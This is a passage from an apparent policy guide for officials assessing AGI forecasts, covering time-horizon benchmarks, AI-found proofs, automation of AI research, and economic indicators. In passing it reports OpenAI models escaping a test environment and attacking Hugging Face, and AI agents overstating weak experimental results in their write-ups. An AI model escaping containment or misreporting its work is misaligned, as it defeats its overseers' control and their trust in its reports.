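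The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. Past results also can't show how long a trend will last. METR has found no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential at first. Staff should treat the table as a projection that assumes the trend continues, and ask any witness who relies on it why the trend would continue.

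### What a 50 percent success rate hides

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50 percent success rate a low bar. Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of all assignments. When the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people) falls from almost five hours to 27 minutes.

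The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates. It has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that *b* is about 0.58, which would put the model's 95 percent horizon at about two minutes. That number is too uncertain to quote as a measurement, because results that far along the curve depend heavily on a few short tasks, and a single flawed one could move them. But it shows how much the length of the 50 percent horizon depends on accepting failure half the time.

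A 50 percent success rate can also mean either that a model always completes half of the tasks and never the others, or that it has an even chance on each. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying would help only with the inconsistent group. A manager who learned which tasks the model always completed could safely hand those over, so a 50 percent horizon may understate its usefulness to someone who knows it well.

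Real assignments are harder for AI agents than METR's test tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed on tasks from its own researchers. In October they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The 50 percent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, is therefore probably two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

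In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that AI can complete real tasks with 80 percent success only up to a length of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These lengths are 41 and 33 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's results would suggest. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. An expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so the same work counts as a longer task in METR's data than in a company's. Naam allows for a tenfold difference, but his gaps are several times larger than that.

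He is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of a real employee's work. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly in practice is less well supported. It relies on a few months of data from one company, and success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October. AI's practical ability is much lower than the charts suggest, but it is also rising fast.

The biggest difference is probably between work that a computer can check and work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new METR tests that include some work of the second kind. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the skills Salaudeen and colleagues would want to see before accepting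 a claim about general reasoning. METR rates the newest evaluation designs "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below" it for those of a year ago. But there are few tasks that take judgment, and METR doesn't expect to be able to establish a trend in them soon.

### What the mathematical proofs show

The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations avoid most of the flaws in ordinary tests. Contamination can't explain them, because no proof existed for a model to memorize. The human comparison group is every mathematician who has worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Computers can check the reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on a lenient grader, and a proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came first.

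The evidence is about as strong as it gets for the narrow claim that AI can find proofs that the best human mathematicians could not. The proofs are also evidence against the popular argument that small errors must accumulate until any long chain of reasoning fails. A system that could not catch its own errors would be very unlikely to have produced a valid proof that long.

A broader claim is that AI can do the whole job of a research mathematician, which includes deciding what is worth proving and explaining it so that others can build on it. The proofs are only partial evidence for this claim. Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof together, and no one can tell from the result alone how much each contributed. The first computer-checkable version was 17.4 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut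 it to 76,000 lines. AI is evidently getting better at explaining proofs too, though 76,000 lines is still far more than a person could follow in an afternoon.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not show that an AI system is close to AGI. People who are brilliant at mathematics can nearly always manage ordinary office tasks too, but an AI's abilities are much less closely linked. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. Office work also rarely has an automatic check like the one for proofs.

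The proofs should still lead an official to think AGI might come sooner, because they are more likely if AI is advancing quickly towards it than if progress is about to stall. How much sooner depends on whether AI's skill at problems whose answers can be checked spreads to other work. An official can ask a witness who cites the proofs for the best evidence that this spread has begun.

### Do strict standards always favor the skeptic?

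Someone who expects AGI soon could object that this method can never produce a "yes". General intelligence covers an unlimited range of tasks, so a skeptic can always name one that the testers left out, then name another when AI passes that test too. Critics of AI have done this often enough that the complaint is fair.

Strict standards of validity apply to low scores too, so they can undercut reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. If a company says its model is safe because the model failed a hacking test, an official should ask whether the test covered the relevant kinds of attack and whether the testers gave the model the tools and time a real attacker would. METR spends part of every evaluation finding a software setup that brings out a model's abilities, because a poor setup can make a capable model look weak.

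When a test fails to support a claim, an official should rely on the other evidence, which may still suggest a substantial probability that the claim is true. For example, GPQA can't establish that a model reasons well in general, but that isn't evidence that the model reasons badly.

The remaining problem is that people can change their standards after seeing a result, and the best protection is to ask them beforehand what result would count. It has to be one that testers can measure. Marcus, for instance, complains that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent success, but METR explains that an accurate 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A skeptic who will accept nothing less has set a standard that no current result could meet. An official could instead ask that skeptic how long an 80 percent horizon would have to be to count.

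An office can put such an agreement on one page. It might read: "By December 31, 2027, an AI agent will complete at least 80 of 100 new freelance projects that no developer has seen. It gets one attempt at each and no human help. Professionals in each field will compare its work with a paid freelancer's without knowing which is which." Each side then writes down how likely it thinks the agent is to pass, and what it would conclude from a pass or a failure. If the result would not change either side's conclusion, they should pick a different test.

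Both sides should sign the page before testing starts, and the office should keep it. If the agent passes and the skeptic then says that freelance work was never a good measure, the skeptic may have a point, but should have to explain why it seemed like a good measure before the test. An enthusiast who blames a failure on the wrong software setup should have to explain why that setup seemed right beforehand.

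## Checking whether AI is close to automating AI research

Most forecasts that put AGI within a few years depend on AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of developing better ones. Suppose AGI would take twelve more years at the recent pace of progress, arriving in late 2038. If AI's help doubles that pace and nothing else changes, AGI arrives in late 2032. If the pace instead doubles every year, so that companies make two years' worth of progress in 2027, four in 2028 and eight in 2029, AGI arrives around September 2029. Someone can therefore think that today's systems are far from AGI and still expect it before the end of the decade.

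Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement and may never reach it, but that such self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### The forecast given to the Senate

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that AI writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He added that these companies are starting to train AI to do "the whole research process, not just the coding". He did not know when they would succeed, but guessed there was an "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

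The forecast includes an ability, a date and a probability, but no standard for deciding whether AI is doing the whole process. A scale from the research group Epoch AI can supply one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. The claim to test would then be: "There is a 50 percent chance that by December 31, 2028, AI at one or more frontier companies will do all the research and development of new models at AL5." Kokotajlo would have to confirm that he means this.

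His date is close to the companies' own plans. OpenAI is aiming for a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Kokotajlo may also have become more confident since he testified. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by late November, Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Such an explosion would presumably require automated research first, so his probability for the Senate claim should now be above 50 percent too. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a 50 percent chance of automated research by the end of 2028. An office that relies on him should ask for his current estimate.

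### Counting code and counting research

People who discuss this subject often treat four quantities as one. Anthropic is the only company with recent public figures for all of them.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90 percent in September 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Share of research and development that AI leads | 26 percent in August | How much faster the work goes |
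| Speed of the research process | Significantly faster with AI in August, but less than doubled | Whether faster research produces better models |
| Speed of the resulting capability gains | About 1.9 times the earlier rate by October | How much of the change is due to AI |

The amount of code produced is the easiest sign of research automation to measure, but the least informative for an official. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), but nobody at Anthropic thinks research there is 45 times faster.

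The METR researcher Kwa has analyzed figures like these in terms of bottlenecks. If coding became instant, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, in projects that need both in fixed proportions, could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. Faster coding alone therefore can't explain a 45-fold increase in code on such projects. Either engineers now write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or AI has also sped up their other work, and probably both are happening.

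Google DeepMind shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without making faster progress in AI. In October it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal index of AI capabilities was still rising at the same rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

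Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, gave a quite different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant only that AI helps his researchers. An index and a percentage deserve more weight than an interview remark, and staff can ask Google for the index's latest value.

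The share of research that AI leads is closer to Kokotajlo's claim. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure in September. "Leads" corresponds to AL4 on Epoch's scale and means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI led rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. AI did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90 percent of research and development, including the 26 percent that it led.

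Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. An outside evaluator could have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without showing them the models' ratings.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figure shows how the company divides work between people and AI, and a task can move from people to AI without getting done any sooner.

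Extending the trend is also risky. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. A jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests rapid change, but it may also mean that many similar tasks moved from AL3 to AL4 together when a better model came out. Anthropic found no area where Claude works at AL5, so there is not yet a trend to extend for the quantity in Kokotajlo's claim.

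### What agents do without human help

IFP divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth trying. AI agents are much better at software engineering than at research taste.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of research taste. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

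The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all of the same mistakes when it tried one of the two questions.

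Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. The scores were so low that any such bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Stronger models have also come out since.

A company might offer a more flattering result, such as an AI-written paper that passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues explain that this is weak evidence because acceptance depends partly on who reviews the paper. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also produce and submit many papers at little cost and mention only those accepted.

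Epoch AI tested invention more narrowly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention.

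By contrast, Anthropic's models outscored human researchers in an experiment on an open problem in AI safety. IFP reports that the models, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses, scored 97 percent, while two researchers with a similar amount of time scored 23 percent. IFP treats this as evidence of research taste. Kirgis and colleagues classify the experiment differently, because the models could see from an automatic score which attempts had worked. Their classification seems better, since a model with a reliable score needs much less judgment than a researcher who has to decide what would count as an answer.

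Anthropic has also tested judgment more directly, by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This suggests its judgment is improving too. But a project involves a long series of such choices, and the agents in the NeurIPS test did worst at noticing that an earlier choice had been wrong.

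### How much faster AI is improving

An AI that can do little research on its own could still make a company's researchers much faster. Until November, outsiders had almost no way to check whether this was happening. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

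METR then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi quotes the main findings at length.

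METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is now twice as fast, AI's share alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

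There are several reasons to be careful with the doubling. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Capability growth has also nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, when AI agents were doing very little research. Around that time, companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

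More seriously, outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

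The finding still deserves considerable weight. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, a criticism that a company would be unlikely to pay for just before a share sale.

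Epoch AI's findings seem to contradict METR's, but the two are compatible, at least until Anthropic releases models as good as those METR saw. IFP reports that, as of August, Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in capability growth. Epoch tests models that the public can use, while METR's figure includes ones that Anthropic had not released. Zvi thinks the public models alone show at most a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos came out, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. Epoch also follows the whole industry, and a speed-up at one company might not show up in the best score overall.

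### The bottleneck arithmetic

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law helps show how AI can lead only 26 percent of the work while progress doubles. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

A research project that takes 100 days without AI would still take 74 days if AI did 26 days' worth of the work instantly. That makes the project about 1.35 times faster (100/74), and no AI system, however fast, could do better without taking on more of the work. If AI instead did 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster, that part would take 9 days and the whole project would take 19, making it about 5.3 times faster.

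| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI doubles the speed of that share | If AI makes it ten times faster | Ceiling, if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The work that Claude leads could not have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. It makes up 26 percent of the total, so even if it took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also assists with most of the rest. If it makes 90 percent of the work about twice as fast, research overall becomes 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly the speedup METR attributes to AI. The company's figures and METR's are consistent, and both describe people working with a very good assistant.

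They are much harder to reconcile with how Anthropic's staff rate their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true for 90 percent of the work, research would be 5.7 times faster. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. It had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing (METR 2026).

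The table also shows why the last few percent matter so much, since going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. IFP reports that METR has a simple model, based on past trends, in which AI will have automated over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. That date is later than Kokotajlo's, but the two don't directly contradict each other, because he gave only even odds for 2028. METR's model also predates its November findings, and faster trends would presumably make its date earlier.

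AI research could speed up a great deal without being fully automated. If, by the end of 2028, AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster and people still do the rest, Kokotajlo's claim would be wrong, but AI companies would still make five years' worth of progress in one.

The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly that experiments need compute. Writing the code for a training run in a minute doesn't shorten the run, and companies can't easily buy enough compute to remove this limit. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their compute for AI research and development. Even if they stopped serving customers, they could only about double their compute for research.

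Specialists disagree widely about how tight this limit is. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts that gain at about 40 times faster labor. Its writer's own guess is about 5 times. If each further doubling of labor speed multiplies progress by the same amount, even a real 12-fold gain in labor speed would make progress only 1.6 times faster on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times faster on the writer's guess.

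The share *f* is also hard to measure. It should be a share of the time the work took before AI, but AI now does many things that nobody would have had time for, and counting those makes *f* look too large. Faster research does not guarantee equally fast gains in capability, because the easiest improvements may already have been made. But the formula could also underestimate progress, since AI might find ways to learn as much from fewer experiments or come up with ideas that people would have missed.

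### Two readings of the evidence

On the faster reading, the pace of Anthropic's progress has already doubled and is likely to increase further. METR saw no major limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its view of these limits several times and is not confident. AI's time horizons are growing quickly. The agents that failed to write publishable papers used models that companies have since replaced, and misjudging a budget looks like a fault that training could fix. Someone who accepts all this could easily think Kokotajlo's 50 percent is too low.

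On the slower reading, one company has sped up on the kind of task that is easiest to check, partly for reasons other than AI. Google DeepMind found no similar speedup in October. AI still needs people for every part of Anthropic's research that has been measured. It most clearly lacks judgment, which is hard to train because there is no automatic way to score it. IFP adds that gains in areas such as mathematics may not carry over to messier work, or that companies may run short of useful data. A lack of computing power for experiments could slow even a company whose AI had excellent judgment.

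People who favor the slower reading don't necessarily think automation by 2028 is very unlikely. Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If that explosion requires automated research, he should give Kokotajlo's Senate claim at least the same chance. Patel writes that the two men did not consider the gap between them huge.

The evidence about speed favors the faster reading, but Kokotajlo's claim is about autonomy, where the evidence favors the slower one. METR's doubling supports his claim only indirectly, by making it more likely that companies will soon have much better models to try. The present evidence doesn't favor 50 percent over 25 or 65. It does weigh heavily, and equally, against the claims that AI makes no difference to AI research and that AI is already building itself.

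### What would separate the readings by the end of 2027

The two readings predict different results for 2027. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Observation by December 2027 | On the faster reading | On the slower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take on the questions of ten new unpublished papers, and the papers' authors grade the results | The authors would accept at least three | The authors reject nearly all, for similar reasons as in 2026 |
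| Share of Anthropic's research and development at AL5 | At least 10 percent, including some choice of research questions | Zero, or only routine engineering |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | At least three times the rate before October 2025 | Twice that rate or less |
| Epoch AI's index of public models | Clearly faster growth than before August 2026 | The earlier trend continues |
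| Outside assessments at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Speed-ups at least as large as Anthropic's in 2026 | Little or no speed-up |

The public index is the easiest to check because anyone can look it up. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as good as METR's figures imply, public scores should rise faster once the company sells them or its competitors catch up. That would confirm the speed-up but wouldn't show that AI can work alone. The unpublished papers and the AL5 share are more informative about Kokotajlo's claim. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, and Anthropic intends to publish its automation index regularly.

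Slower growth in 2027 could also mean that the companies had slowed down on purpose. Kokotajlo told the Senate that real restraint would slow the trend toward automated research. An office should therefore record what the companies have agreed to and how much compute they use for research. If growth slows while compute use keeps rising, that supports the view that automated research is further away. If the companies have cut their compute use, the slowdown is much weaker evidence of what AI could have done.

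## Choosing indicators to follow over time

An agreed test settles one question on one date. Between such dates, an office also needs to check a few indicators regularly, which are observable measures that bear on a disputed question. A forecast that seemed sensible in spring may be out of date by autumn. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if AGI is only a few years away. In late 2025, while they were working on their guide, four frontier companies released major new models within 25 days.

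### What makes an indicator useful

A non-specialist can judge a proposed indicator by asking four things:

- Do people who disagree about AGI expect different values?
- Would it be hard for a company to change the number without changing what it measures?
- Does someone independent report it?
- Will it move early enough for officials to act?

The monthly count of layoffs that employers blame on AI does badly on most of these. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The thirtyfold drop from May to October does not reflect a drop in AI's ability to replace workers. The count depends on the reason an employer chooses to give, and the economist Ilian Mihov told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that big technology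 companies use AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic. The count also misses jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

Data-center spending is harder to fake, but a rise in 2027 won't help an official choose between someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who sees an investment bubble, because both can predict that rise.

Few indicators do well on all four questions. Anthropic's figures on AI-led research should change early, but the company produces them itself. National productivity statistics are independent but will probably change late. An office therefore needs to follow a mix of indicators.

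### How RAND rates the usual signals

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people often cite about AGI timelines. They give high ratings to capital investment, trends in compute, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it, get a medium rating because they could break down if methods change. Predictions of a specific year and forecasts of AI's economic impact get low ratings.

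A high rating means a signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts the date of AGI well. Compute trends show how much computing power companies have available to train AI models, and investment shows what the industry believes.

The high rating for the shift in forecasts seems generous, because the forecasts are not really independent of one another. An office that tracked only compute would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The low rating for economic impact applies to forecasts of it, while measurements of past impact can be much more reliable.

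### What changed during 2026

The RAND guide also lists five areas to monitor and describes the state of each in early 2026. Most of those descriptions are now out of date.

| Area | Early 2026 | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Expert level on some science questions, well below it on unfamiliar problems | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the Navier–Stokes problem | Large |
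| Research automation | AI speeds up coding, while people choose the strategy and new ideas | AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, but none of it without people | Large, though far from complete |
| Economic use | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics | A quarter of US businesses use AI, and effects on productivity are small and disputed | Small |
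| Compute investment | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Companies' AI-related capital spending tops $1 trillion for the year | Large for total spending, which doesn't reveal the cost of one run |
| Security-sensitive abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI models have escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Large for hacking |

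The entry on reasoning was already doubtful when RAND published it in April. It cites a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-2 as an example of a task on which AI was well below expert level, but elsewhere the guide reports that a Google model had scored roughly 85 percent on that test by February. The entry on security also needs care, because the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence about hacking but very little evidence about biological weapons, which the guide puts in the same category.

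Economic use has changed least, and people who doubt that AGI is near often point to this.

### Business adoption

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 19.8 percent had on May 3. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share has since reached 25.0 percent, and that 28.2 percent expect to be using AI within six months. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

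Changing the wording of a survey question can move an indicator more than months of real change. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described adoption as flatlining after the Census Bureau released figures in November 2025. The article's analysis, which weighted businesses by number of employees, found that the share using AI had slipped to 11 percent. But the Bureau had been asking only about AI used "in producing goods or services". That month it began to ask about "any business function", and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found an employment-weighted share of 32 percent for November to January. Most of the increase must have come from the new question.

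Large firms use AI more, so the same working paper found that only 18 percent of firms used it when each firm counted equally. Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that 78 percent of US firms used some kind of AI, according to their executives. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported on a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs program for small businesses. Of those surveyed, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

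A witness could therefore truthfully quote any figure from 18 to 86 percent. An office should choose one series and keep using it. The employment-weighted Census share is probably best for judging economic effects, because it gives a national bank more weight than a two-person shop. But a firm that uses AI to draft a single email still counts as a user in that measure.

### Growth and productivity

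Another common indicator is AI's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated this contribution with the Federal Reserve's main economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to US production, so the extra investment raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices also led people to spend more, which brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent.

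Furman deliberately left out any gains from using AI, so his 0.3 percent would be the same if the new data centers stood idle. If investment keeps growing, he expects the figure to reach about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028, which would also require no improvement in AI. The estimate is useful for judging how exposed the economy is to a fall in AI investment, but it has almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

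Productivity, or output per hour of work, is more relevant. US productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that removes the effects of adding equipment and of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman does see signs of gains from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

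### Why slow economic change does not refute a capability claim

National statistics are averages, which can hide a large change in a few places. In July Furman told Yicai that most companies have not really used AI on a large scale. He said others have staff working out how to use it and are less productive for now, while perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

Suppose AI makes companies that produce 10 percent of the country's output 10 percent more productive over three years, while companies still learning to use it, which produce 30 percent of output, become 2 percent less productive. The first group adds 1 percent to national productivity and the second subtracts 0.6 percent. The net gain is 0.4 percent, or little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Economists could hardly distinguish that from normal fluctuations, even though AI would have raised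 productivity substantially in a tenth of the economy.

The available evidence is consistent with this. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89 percent of firms in four countries said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. The firms answered in the winter of 2025–26, so their answers also reflect much weaker models than today's.

Slow economic change counts against claims about deployment and societal effects. If a company had spent three years selling AI that it said could do most office work cheaply, and adoption and productivity had barely risen, officials would have good reason to doubt the claim. They should at least ask what was stopping customers from using the product.

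### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing people, the first signs may be in hiring for junior jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

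The 19 percent figure is the gap between young people's employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, not the share of jobs AI eliminated. Young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the others, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat, the gap would have been only about 11 percent.

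Several facts suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. But InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that the researchers do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and the gaps are larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

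Studies of whole workforces find much smaller effects. Goldman Sachs estimated that 10 percent exposure to AI was associated with annual employment growth only 0.1 percentage points lower in the United States, Canada and France, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). In a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, described in the same article, 11 percent of businesses that used AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those that did not. These results are consistent with the Stanford finding, because a company can hire fewer graduates without cutting its existing staff.

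The gap could also widen suddenly without any advance in AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make automation layoffs. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, so this could soon matter. Anyone following the gap should check whether unemployment is rising across the economy before attributing a wider gap to a new AI model.

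### Investment and revenue

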